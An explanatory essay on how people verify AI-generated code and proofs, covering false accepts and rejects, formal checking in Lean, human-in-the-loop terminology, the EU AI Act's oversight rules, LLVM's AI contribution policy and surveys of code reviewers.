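# Human verification of AI outputs, and how informal and formal checking differ

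## What it means to check an AI output

Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, write computer programs and mathematical proofs on request. Some of these outputs are wrong, and the wrong ones often look much like the right ones. Checking an output is whatever the person who asked for it does, or has someone or something else do, to decide whether to use it. Programmers and mathematicians both check outputs, but they use different tools, and their terms do not always match. Two small examples illustrate most of the ideas.

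In the first, a programmer asks a model for a Python function that takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. This is problem 58 in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) prints ChatGPT's answer to it. The function finds the shared elements and sorts them, but its last line turns the sorted list into a set, a data structure that does not keep order. Given [5,3,2,8] and [3,2], it returns [2,3], which is right. Given [6,8,1] as both lists, it should return [1,6,8], but the usual version of Python gives [8,1,6]. The bug is easy to miss because Python places whole numbers in a set this small by their remainder on division by eight, so 2, 3 and 4 come out in order by luck, while 8 has remainder zero and comes before 1.

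In the second case, a mathematician asks for a proof and gets a page of prose and symbols that can't be run. Something similar happened with problem 367 on a website that collects the questions of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In a first-person account excerpted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*, a contributor asked Google's Gemini Deepthink to prove an identity on which a larger argument about the problem relied. In about ten minutes, the model proved the identity and confirmed the larger argument. The contributor then spent half an hour reworking the proof by hand into a more elementary one. After that, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI tool from the startup Harmonic, to put the result into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, which took another two to three hours. This raises the question of what each of the three steps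 added.

### Specification, verification and validation

A specification states what an output must satisfy. The function's specification is an English sentence, and the proof's is the theorem. A set of tests can also serve as a specification. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced HumanEval, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected answer. The paper refers to test-driven development, in which programmers turn the requirements into tests before they write any code. ChatGPT's function passed its tests but violated the English specification, because the specification requires sorted order for every pair of lists and the tests check only some pairs.

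Verification means checking an output against a stated criterion and deciding whether to accept or reject it. Validation means checking that the criterion itself is what the user needed. Software engineers usually explain the difference with two questions from Barry Boehm (1984), which GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats. The question for verification is "am I building the product right?" and the question for validation is "am I building the right product?" The engineering standard IEEE 1012-2004, as reproduced in the Department of Energy's *Verification* entry, describes verification as checking whether the products of a development phase satisfy the conditions imposed at its start, taking those conditions as given.

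An output can pass verification but fail validation, and Erdős problem 124 is a good example. In November 2025 Aristotle produced a Lean proof of it. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, asked whether the result was a big deal. Within the hour the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the problem should confirm that the formal statement was correct before everyone got excited. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes two later comments. Alexeev believed that the Lean statement was faithful to the problem as the website worded it, and slightly stronger. Terence Tao observed that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, without which the problem followed from a known result, Brown's criterion. If both are right, verification succeeded, since the proof was sound and the formal statement matched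 the written one, but validation failed because Erdős had misstated the problem he meant to pose.

A criterion can also be too narrow to support the claim that someone bases on it. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of problem 333 on Christmas morning 2025 and announced it as the first Erdős problem that a model had solved by itself before any human had. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. The objection concerned the result's novelty rather than the proof's correctness, and nobody can establish novelty by reading the proof.

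Researchers do not use these words consistently. Määttä, Arif and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?*, note that related studies refer variously to verifying, double-checking, assessing and inspecting code. In their survey of 163 software professionals in Finland, they used "validation" for any behaviour meant to raise confidence that the code matches the user's intent, partly because pilot participants found that word easier to understand. A finding that developers "validate" AI code may therefore mean that they compared it with the requirements, questioned the requirements, or just looked it over.

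### The two errors a check can make

A check can fail by passing a wrong output, called a false accept, or by refusing a right one, called a false reject. HumanEval's original tests, which averaged fewer than ten per problem, falsely accepted the function with the stray set. To find out how often this happened, Liu and colleagues built HumanEval+, an extended version with an average of about 764 tests per problem. They had ChatGPT write some awkward inputs for each problem, then used a program to alter those inputs and make many more. They ran the candidate function and a reference solution on all of them and counted any disagreement against the candidate.

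Across 26 models, the measured pass rates fell by up to 19.3 to 28.9 percent, depending on how many attempts each model got per problem. The programs that passed the old tests but failed the new ones were false accepts. They were spread unevenly across models, and two open models that had ranked no higher than ChatGPT on the old tests ranked above it on the new ones. Those models are long out of date, but the extended tests are still in use, for instance in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026). Even 764 tests are only a sample, so they lower the rate of false accepts but aren't guaranteed to bring it to zero.

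False rejects get less attention, probably because they cause no visible accident. Liu and colleagues found that many task descriptions were too vague to determine what the program should do, for example whether it had to handle negative numbers. A program could therefore fit a reasonable reading of the description and still fail the tests. As a partial remedy, they added the missing conditions to the problems as assertions, such as one requiring n to be greater than zero. They also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong, which can make the tests reject correct programs and pass programs that share the reference's mistake.

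Readers of proofs make false rejects too. In November 2025, Wouter van Doorn posted progress on Erdős problem 1102, which he had worked out without AI. According to Quanta Magazine, Tao replied that he had found a flaw, but van Doorn quickly convinced him that the argument was fine. Van Doorn could correct the false reject because he was there to answer and understood his own proof. Someone who has merely copied a proof from a chatbot may not be able to do the same.

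It is necessary to know both error rates, since a check can drive either one to zero by itself: refuse everything and there are no false accepts. Even both together do not tell a user how far to trust an accepted output. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's outputs is right, and a check accepts a share $a$ of the wrong ones and refuses a share $r$ of the right ones. Among the outputs that get through, the share that is wrong is

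$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{(1-p)\,a + p\,(1-r)}$$

Suppose, hypothetically, that a check accepts 25 percent of wrong functions ($a$) and rejects 5 percent of right ones ($r$). If 80 out of 100 functions are right, it passes 76 right ones and 5 wrong ones, so about 6 percent of the accepted code is bad. If only 20 are right, it passes 19 right ones and 20 wrong ones, so more than half of the accepted code is bad. The same check may therefore work well on easy requests but badly on hard ones, where more of the code it receives is wrong.

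### In the loop and on the loop

Much of the discussion of checking uses the phrase "human in the loop". The loop comes from control engineering, where a system acts, measures the result and adjusts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The debate over autonomous weapons later added a middle category, "human on the loop". Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it.

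A process with a human in the loop stops and waits for the person's decision, while one with a human on the loop continues unless the person intervenes. For example, a coding agent might ask its user's permission before every change to a file (in the loop) or make the changes while the user watches (on the loop). People seem to drift from the first arrangement to the second. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks unusual.

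DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, thinks the military should drop the phrase, partly because whether someone is in the loop depends on which process one means. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a programmer who lets an agent edit freely but reads the final result before merging it into the product is on the loop for the edits and in the loop for the merge. The term is still usable, but only if one says which decision it refers to. Some software developers also use "on the loop" for a much more active job than watching for trouble. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) applies it to people who build and maintain the specifications, quality checks and guidance that steer an agent, and who repair those instead of the code when the result disappoints.

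DiNapoli also complains that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person contributes, and he seems right. According to Human Rights Watch, the operator of Israel's Iron Dome missile defence must decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. That operator is in the loop by any definition, but whether the decision amounts to human verification depends on what evidence the operator had the chance to examine, and one cannot infer that from the word "loop".

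### Who checks, and in what medium

"Human-in-the-loop" describes who makes the decision, while "informal" and "formal" describe the medium in which the checking takes place. They are therefore not rival methods, though people often treat them that way.

In informal verification, a person or a model reads an argument or a program and judges it by reasoning about it in natural language. There is no fixed list of permitted steps, so the reader has to understand each step and find it convincing.

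Formal verification means proving that an output satisfies a specification written in a formal language, with a program checking every step of the proof. The rules are finite and explicit, so checking whether a step follows them is mechanical. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this.

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2025) draw the same distinction between informal and formal proofs in *Thinking Machines*. They regret the word "informal" because it suggests something second-rate, and mention "prose proofs" as an alternative. They admit that the border is not sharp. In his geometry, David Hilbert states his axioms and definitions explicitly but argues in ordinary sentences, so his proofs are hard to classify.

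Running the code is a third medium, in which the checker observes what the program does on chosen inputs rather than judging its text or proving something about it. Määttä and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programmers checked generated code by running it, among other methods, and add that people can now ask an AI to do the testing or the critique for them. Pairing each possible checker with each possible medium gives nine combinations.

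| Who checks | In natural language | By running the code | In a formal system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Nine mathematicians comment on the correctness of an OpenAI model's proof | A programmer tries the function on a few lists and looks at the results | A mathematician reads the Lean statement of Erdős problem 124 to see whether it is the right problem |
| A model | A fresh chatbot looks for errors in another chatbot's proof | A coding agent writes tests for a function, runs them and interprets the failures | Aristotle certifies the proof of Erdős problem 728 |
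| A conventional program | Almost nothing: prose offers no fixed rules to apply | A test suite passes or fails a HumanEval solution | Lean accepts or rejects a proof |

The bottom left cell is nearly empty because, according to Asperti and colleagues, establishing that an informal proof is valid requires understanding each step. Language models can at least attempt this, so the cell above it is full. *The Counterfeit Conundrum* (2024), for instance, asked models to read a program and say whether it "exactly matches the specification". In the formal column, a model such as Aristotle can write the proof, but people trust a Lean proof because Lean accepts it. Epoch AI relies on this in a benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, where a model must supply a complete Lean proof or disproof. The person in the top right cell is mostly validating, because fully formal proofs tend to be too long to read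 line by line, while the statement at the top is usually short enough to read.

Whether a check is informal and whether it has a human in the loop are separate questions, as the table shows, and all four combinations occur or easily could. The nine mathematicians whose comments on the proof OpenAI published in May 2026 checked it informally, in prose. An informal check need not involve a person, though. Liam Price, an amateur who works with Barreto, feeds one chatbot's proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot and repeats the process until the result looks workable, as Quanta Magazine describes. A formal check can
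 have a human in the loop, for example if a mathematician must approve the statement of a Lean proof before anyone may announce it. An automatic test suite that lets code through with nobody watching is neither informal nor human-in-the-loop.

A single output can also fall into more than one cell. The proof that the nine mathematicians discussed was a counterexample to Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. According to a mathematician's account quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, Alexeev, by then at OpenAI, announced on 26 June 2026 that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean version of the proof that assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. Lean could check every step without fatigue, but only the mathematicians could judge whether the argument was important and say where its ideas came from.

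## What counts as human verification

Researchers disagree about how much a person must do to count as having verified an AI output. On the loosest view, anything that makes the user more confident is enough, while on the strictest, the user's verdict must also be correct. Someone who asks whether a colleague checked a piece of code usually means something in between.

### Rival definitions

In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) observed 20 programmers using GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code as the user types. They define "validation" as "any behavior meant to increase user's confidence that the generated code matches their intent". In one example, Emily, a fictional user based on people in the study, wants a histogram of the first digits of the Fibonacci numbers but doesn't know matplotlib, a Python charting library. She asks Copilot for several suggestions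 and looks closely at three. The three are similar and use common commands, so she feels confident that Copilot has understood the task. She then copies part of the first suggestion, runs it and looks at the chart.

The first suggestion, as printed in the paper, has a bug. It sets the bar edges at the integers from 0 to 9, and matplotlib includes the last edge in the last bar, so the last bar combines the 8s and 9s. Roughly 5 percent of Fibonacci numbers start with an 8 and slightly fewer with a 9, so the combined bar is about as tall as the bar for 4. Someone who only saw a plausible chart might miss the bug, though counting the bars would reveal it. Comparing the three suggestions wouldn't help much, since two of them share the bug.

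By this definition, Emily validated her code even if she missed the bug, because the definition depends on her purpose, not on whether she succeeded. That is reasonable for Barke and colleagues, who wanted to describe everything programmers do with suggestions, but validation in this sense is a poor basis for telling anyone else that the code is right.

Määttä and colleagues later copied the study's definition word for word for their Finnish survey. A related large survey based its questions on the same study but called the activity "evaluation". Määttä and colleagues also switch to "evaluation" for the interviews that follow their survey, explaining that their interest goes beyond validation and verification in any strict sense.

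### A formula for verifiability

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go to the other end. They argue that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them, and they define verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's outputs are correct with respect to the task's requirements. To make this measurable, they define verifiability as

$$V(H,C)=\mathbb{E}_{(o,z_H)}\big[\mathcal{A}(s_H,\;y^*(o,z_H))\big]$$

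$H$ is the user and $C$ is the coding agent. The output $o$ includes the agent's intermediate work as well as the final code. $z_H$ is the specification the user has in mind, which may include things the user never typed. $s_H$ is the user's judgement of $o$ against $z_H$, which may be mistaken, and $y^*(o,z_H)$ is the true verdict. $\mathcal{A}$ scores how well $s_H$ agrees with $y^*(o,z_H)$, for instance 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many outputs and intentions. A user who wanted a sorted list and accepted the HumanEval function with the stray set would score 0 for that function.

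This improves on confidence as a standard, because a user who is confident but wrong gets no credit. But plain accuracy, the example of $\mathcal{A}$ that Wang and colleagues give, can rank people badly. Suppose 90 of an agent's 100 functions are right. Ann accepts all of them unread, so 90 of her judgments are correct and her $V$ is 0.90. Ben reads them all, accepts 80 of the 90 right ones and rejects 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so his $V$ is 0.89. Ann scores higher, although 10 percent of the functions she accepts are wrong, compared with about 1 percent of those he accepts. A different choice of $\mathcal{A}$ would fix this. If the 10 wrong functions carry as much total weight as the 90 right ones, Ann's $V$ drops to 0.50 and Ben's stays at 0.89.

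Other gaps are harder to fill. The formula has no term for effort, though Ben may have spent a week on what took Ann a minute. Wang and colleagues ask how much human effort a judgement demands, and how much communication users can bear before overload degrades their judgement, but they leave both questions open. The formula also doesn't account for how the user arrived at the verdict, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful reading. And it requires the true verdict $y^*$, which nobody has for new work, where the user's judgement is needed. In practice, one can estimate $V$ only in experiments where the right answers are already known.

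Finally, $V$ describes a user and an agent over a range of tasks, so Ben's manager can't tell from his 0.89 whether he read the function that went out on Friday. $V$ measures how well checking works, and one also needs a way to decide whether checking took place. These are separate questions because a careful reader may verify something and still get it wrong, as Tao did when he thought he had found a flaw in van Doorn's argument.

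### Six conditions

A definition of human verification that applies to single decisions and is stricter than Barke and colleagues' needs about six conditions. The check must have a definite object and a stated criterion. The person must have access to the evidence, examine it, be competent to judge it, and have the power to reject the output. The check must also be independent of whatever produced the output. This definition is a proposal, not an established standard, and all six conditions are open to objections.

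The object being verified has to be definite because people otherwise approve one thing and use another. If a coding agent keeps editing after its user has read the changes, the user has verified a version that no longer exists. The object can be definite even if only part of it is checked. A factory inspector who samples one bolt in a hundred is verifying the batch, using the sampled bolts as evidence. Similarly, although supervising an agent that takes hundreds of small steps means watching a process, the whole run can be the object if somebody decides beforehand which run the check covers and how many of its steps to sample.

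Without a stated criterion, one person can accept a function and another can reject it without disagreeing, because each has a different requirement in mind. The best objection to requiring a stated criterion comes from scientific programming. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) point out in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* that scientists often write code to explore data or simulate systems they cannot observe directly, so they don't already know what the correct result looks like. The requirements emerge along with the science, and testing may consist of an expert looking at diagnostic plots. Requiring a written specification would dismiss a lot of real skill. But an expert who examines a plot is checking for something, such as a total that should stay constant, and can usually say what it is by the time they accept or reject the code. If they can't, they are probably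 still exploring.

Approving an output without examining any evidence adds no information about whether it is correct. Nobody examines everything. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they have never read, and programmers trust compilers they have never inspected. Relying on a good source is sensible, but it isn't verification, and it helps to record which parts of a conclusion were verified and which rest on a source. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, after surveying 239 practitioners about AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). They call reviewing these an "evidence-ownership problem", meaning that reviewers need to know who can substantiate the claims behind a generated change. They recommend that review tools distinguish generated claims from evidence that a person has validated.

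Competence matters because if someone can't tell right code from wrong, their verdict doesn't depend on whether the code is right, however long they look. But a strict test of competence would disqualify many of the people who benefit from AI coding tools. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains and the most difficulty reviewing what agents produce. However, the competence a person needs depends on what they are checking. An accountant who can't program can verify that a script gives the right totals for last year's books, because she knows those totals, but not that it stores her clients' data safely. Beginners can usually verify something about an output, and they go wrong when they claim to have verified more than that.

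A check should be independent of the producer because a check that shares the producer's mistakes will pass them. If a check misses a quarter of wrong outputs, adding a second check with unrelated errors reduces the share missed by both to a sixteenth, while adding one that misses the same outputs leaves it at a quarter. No human check is fully independent. Readers see the model's comments and variable names before they form their own view, and a user who misunderstood the problem when writing the request will bring the same misunderstanding to the check. Partial independence still helps, since authors find mistakes in their own drafts. A reasonable minimum is some evidence that could reveal a mistake even if the producer made it consistently, such as one example worked out by hand.

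A verifier, unlike a commentator, has the power to reject an output while its effects can still be prevented or undone. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a smart home and makes a mistake when told to unlock the front door, which nobody can undo the way programmers undo a change to code. The condition seems right if the power to reject is tied to a particular decision. The nine mathematicians who commented on OpenAI's proof had no obvious power to stop OpenAI from announcing it, but they can reasonably be said to have verified it because they controlled their own endorsement, which other people relied on. The condition is also easy to satisfy on paper without satisfying it in practice. A reviewer whose boss resents every delay has less power than the rules suggest, and Määttä and colleagues note that deadlines and rising expectations may push professionals towards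 less attentive evaluation.

Määttä and colleagues might resist any fixed list. They argue that we can't say what counts as sufficiently careful evaluation under a deadline without attending to the experiences of the people involved. That may well be true of how much care is enough, which depends on the stakes and the time available. Competence and independence are matters of degree for the same reason. But reading the code is still a different activity from reading a paragraph about it.

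### Hard cases

Many people who say they tested AI code mean that they ran it. When O'Brien and colleagues sorted 527 researchers' accounts of using AI tools, they counted "I tested the suggestion" as running the code by hand unless the account mentioned something like unit tests. A run without error shows only that the code runs on that input, and the function with the stray set also ran without error. In such a case the Python interpreter does the checking, and it checks only whether it can carry out each instruction. A user who compares the result with an answer worked out beforehand has made a real check, though only for one input.

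Approval after a glance is harder to classify. Barke and colleagues describe Axel, a confident Python programmer, who accepts the suggested end of a line in a fraction of a second. The suggestion splits a text at an arrow, as he already intended, and he can see all of it at once, so his approval meets the conditions. But Axel also judges longer suggestions quickly, by looking for familiar function names and the control flow he expects. He then examines only the code's outline and could easily miss a stray set. Whether the person took in everything the verdict depends on is a better test than the time spent.

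Some users ask the model to explain its own code. O'Brien and colleagues cite interviews with 14 scientists in which this came up alongside running the code and reading it line by line. The explanation is another output from the same source, so by itself it fails the independence condition. It may also do harm, since experiments with AI decision aids, which O'Brien and colleagues also cite, found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more whether or not it is right. An explanation can still help a user read the code. For example, a user told that the last line keeps the list in order can check that line, using the code itself as evidence.

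Wang and colleagues argue that tests the AI generates together with the code are no longer independent evidence, and that users now have to check whether the tests capture their intent, which shifts the work without reducing it. They seem right about a user who only sees that the tests pass. A user who reads the tests and agrees with each expected answer has done more, because a person has now endorsed the criterion. Passing the tests then verifies the code on those inputs, but not on any others. For example, most readers would approve a test in which [5,3,2,8] and [3,2] should give [2,3], and the faulty function would pass it.

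Reading a formal statement but not its proof is similar, since a person again reads the criterion and a machine does the rest. A mathematician reads the theorem at the top of a Lean file, decides that it expresses the intended claim, and lets the kernel check the proof. She has not verified the proof herself. But the kernel checks every step, whereas tests only sample a program's behaviour, and the kernel's errors are largely unrelated to the model's. She can therefore reasonably accept the theorem if she has read the statement correctly, which can be difficult.

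Signing off a summary usually doesn't count as verification, because the person has examined a document about the output and not the output itself. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful about summaries, and suggest that agents should produce them where they help, for example a short file on how a data pipeline handled missing values. This can work if the user checks the claims in the file. A user who reads that the pipeline dropped 40 incomplete rows, and then counts the rows, has verified that claim. A director who signs because an engineer has read the code is relying on the engineer's verification, so the director's part is better called "authorisation".

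### What laws and projects require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. According to the law firm Cooley, these include systems used in employment decisions, education, credit and law enforcement, so ordinary use of a coding assistant would normally fall outside the article. The article does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from August 2026 for stand-alone systems and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

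Most of Article 14 concerns what people must be able to do. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated at 27 July 2026, providers must supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, monitor it and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. On this wording alone, an organisation could apparently comply even if its staff never checked a particular output against a criterion. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for the organisation that uses the system, including choosing suitable overseers and supporting them.

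Remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database, is subject to a much stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This comes close to meeting the six conditions, although two people looking at the same blurred photograph can still make the same mistake. The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

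Strangers can send open-source projects AI-written code that volunteers then have to read. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, these projects' policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. LLVM, a compiler project, lets contributors use any tools they like, but "there must be a human in the loop". Contributors must read and review everything a model generated before they ask other project members to review it.

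LLVM took several months to arrive at this wording. The news site It's FOSS reports that the first proposal borrowed heavily from the policy of Fedora, a version of Linux, and would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of non-test code. Under an October 2025 draft in LLVM's *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2025), contributors would have had to "review, test, and understand" whatever they submitted. In December, Kant (2025) commented on the same document that another project, QEMU, had a much stricter policy. The text was still under review in mid-January, when its author, Kleckner (2026), mentioned positive feedback from the project council. The published policy doesn't mention testing, but it requires contributors to be able to answer questions about their work, which is harder to fake.

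| Condition | Article 14 in general | Article 14 on biometric matches | LLVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite object | The system while in use | One match | One contribution |
| Stated criterion | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Whether the match is right | Quality high enough to justify a maintainer's time |
| Evidence | Enough to interpret the output | Left open | All the generated code or text |
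| Competence | Competence and training, under Article 26 | Competence and training | Ability to answer questions; newcomers start small |
| Independence | Awareness of automation bias | Two people, separately | A maintainer reviews after the contributor |
| Power to reject | Disregard, override, reverse or stop | Either person can withhold confirmation | The contributor can withhold the work; maintainers can refuse it |

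LLVM's criterion is unusual because the policy exists mainly to protect maintainers' time. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. The policy also treats the contributor as the author of whatever the model wrote. This makes the contributor accountable, but it also means that the first human review is like proofreading one's own work, done by someone who wants the project to accept it. The maintainer's review is still the more independent check.

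The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, and review tools that publish comments no human has reviewed. The one exception so far is a bot that maintains the files for the build tool Bazel, perhaps because mistakes in those files tend to break the build and so are noticed quickly. One of LLVM's examples of good practice is a contribution that comes with a proof from Alive2, which checks whether optimised code still behaves like the original. LLVM calls such a proof a strong signal of value and correctness, and a maintainer can give it weight without knowing how carefully the contributor read the code.

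## How people check AI-written code, and how well

LLVM's policy sets out what contributors should do with AI-written code, but they may not follow it. Much of the evidence on what people actually do comes from surveys, in which they describe their own habits. Logs and eye trackers record behaviour more directly, but even a complete record of a review doesn't show whether the reviewer reached the right verdict. To measure that, researchers have to give reviewers code whose faults the researchers already know, then count the reviewers' mistakes.

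### What people say they do

O'Brien and colleagues surveyed researchers in July and August 2025. Almost all the respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and the median respondent had programmed for six years. Each described one recent task they had done with an AI tool, usually ChatGPT, and how they had decided whether the output was acceptable. Of the 527 accounts, 506 had enough detail to classify, and the percentages below are based on those.

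Running the code is the most common check, appearing in 52.8 percent of the accounts. Inspecting the output appears in 22.5 percent, reading the code in 19.4 percent, and looking at a plot in 16.2 percent. Automated tests appear in only 2.8 percent and review by another person in 2 percent. Six people checked the mathematics by hand, and two consulted a second AI tool. About half of the accounts include a single check.

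These figures are probably too low, because the coders counted only what respondents wrote down. Someone who reported looking at a plot did not count as having run the code, even though making the plot required running it. Some respondents may also have overstated their checking to seem diligent. Still, the figure for tests is surprisingly small, given that 28.7 percent of the same respondents said they regularly use unit tests. Many of them apparently did not test the AI's code, or did not think the tests worth mentioning. The tasks may explain this, since few people write a test suite for a script that reshapes one table.

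The checks also varied with the task. In 31 of 88 accounts of debugging, people mentioned only running the code, typically to see whether the error had gone away. This is weak evidence, because skipping the rows of data that caused an error also removes the error message. People doing mathematical or scientific computing were more careful, and only 7 of 59 relied on running the code alone. Others compared the results with textbook examples, an older program's output, or a few values worked out by hand. Of the 100 people making charts, 56 looked at the chart, and one called the result "literally visually validated". Looking is a reasonable way to check a change of colour, but not Emily's histogram, in which the last bar combined two digits and still looked plausible.

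O'Brien and colleagues think it is more useful to ask whether a check brings in an independent point of comparison than whether it is formal. In their view, running the code, looking at its output and asking the same AI for an explanation all stay within the exchange between the user and the tool, whereas a hand calculation, a reference implementation or a colleague brings in something from outside. At most 99 of the accounts, about a fifth of the total, mention reference material, a known result, another person or a calculation by hand.

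This may be too harsh on people who inspect the output. One respondent checked a matrix for asymmetry, knowing independently of the model that it should be symmetric. Another ran the code on two small data files they had made so that the right answer was easy to see. This was a real test against an independently chosen answer, even though it would be classed as merely running the code.

Professional reviewers describe stricter habits. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They recruited respondents from 31 countries through open-source projects and LinkedIn, and 78.2 percent had already reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. One question was about a change that was probably not wrong but that the reviewer could not fully verify in the time available.

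| Answer (percent of respondents) | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Would block the change until the doubt is resolved | 19.4 | 43.9 |
| Would ask for specific evidence before approving | 44.7 | 28.7 |
| Would approve and record the doubt | 19.8 | 5.5 |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0 | 23.8 |
| Own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5 | 55.2 |
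| Runs or inspects tests to verify difficult logic | 52.1 | 65.0 |
| Rewrites part of the code to verify difficult logic | 11.1 | 20.5 |

More respondents run or inspect tests for AI-written code than for human-written code, but fewer regard tests as enough, perhaps because they suspect that the AI wrote the tests too. One respondent said, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." More than half said they approve AI-written code once they can reason through the critical cases themselves, yet fewer reported simulating difficult logic in their heads for AI-written code (46.2 percent) than for human-written code (56.4 percent). This mismatch is harder to explain, but they may run the code to help them reason, or some may have been describing a standard they would like to meet. On average, respondents reported using about as many methods for AI-written code (2.9) as for human-written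 code (3.0), so they claim to check AI-written code differently rather than in more ways.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a similar reluctance. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed a project's automated checks. For every type of change, more people rated the AI-written version lower than higher. The gap was widest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 people rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. For added tests, the numbers were 81 and 39. Experience with code review made no detectable difference.

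Both surveys may exaggerate the contrast. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the question about AI always came second and asked about additional human explanation, so the gaps are upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone. Rahman and colleagues let people answer that authorship made no difference, but anyone who answers the same question twice, once about people and once about AI, can guess the purpose of the comparison. Neither survey measured how many changes respondents blocked at work.

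### What an eye tracker adds

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) watched 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations review code. Each participant had up to ten minutes to read each of four Python files, which averaged 77 lines and were presented as pull requests. Some passages were labelled as generated by a tool called CodeForgeAI and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The tool was fictional, and people had written all of the code before October 2021. The same passage was labelled for some participants and unlabelled for others, so differences in code quality could not explain differences in how people read labelled and unlabelled code.

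The eye tracker recorded pauses longer than 200 milliseconds, when a reader is taking something in, and the jumps between them. Long jumps suggest skimming. Participants spent more time looking at the labelled passages, up to 60 percent more where the code was complex, but their jumps were about as long as before. Khojah and colleagues conclude that people took longer over the code but did not read it more thoroughly. In interviews afterwards, 20 of the 32 said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. The other 12 said they had changed theirs, for instance by paying more attention to whether the logic was correct.

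It is unknown whether the extra time helped. The files contained planted faults, such as wrong variables and missing checks, but Khojah and colleagues did not count how many each person found, and they told participants that they would not assess their performance. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, but this was a correlation, and people may look longer because they have already noticed something odd.

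Reviewers may have spent part of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which described what the code should do and always appeared with the label. This would have little to do with distrust of AI. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, either as a requirement to check the code against or as documentation. If the comparison did take extra time, showing reviewers the prompt might be useful whoever wrote the code, because it gives them a stated criterion.

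### Whether reviewers accept the right code

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) measured whether developers made the right decisions when reviewing code. They asked 385 developers to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision, which each developer could accept or reject. On code-hosting sites such as GitHub, accepting such a revision takes a single click. The code was simple for some participants and complex for others, and the revision was labeled as either human-written or AI-written. Only some of the revisions were correct.

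Developers accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues call accepting a wrong revision "over-compliance", which is the same as a false accept. Which of the study's two labels was used had no statistically supported effect on the outcome, and there was no good evidence that complexity mattered more under one label than the other.

The result on complexity is worrying because models presumably make more mistakes in complex code. In the hypothetical check from the start, about 6 percent of the accepted code was wrong. Suppose that on harder tasks only 60 functions out of 100 are right, instead of 80, and the reader accepts 40 percent of the wrong ones, instead of 25. If the reader still rejects 5 percent of the right ones, they accept 57 right functions and 16 wrong ones, so about 22 percent of the accepted code is wrong. These numbers are invented, but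 they show how more mistakes and weaker checking compound. One scientist surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues said that the longer they work on a piece of code and the more complicated it gets, "the less I read it".

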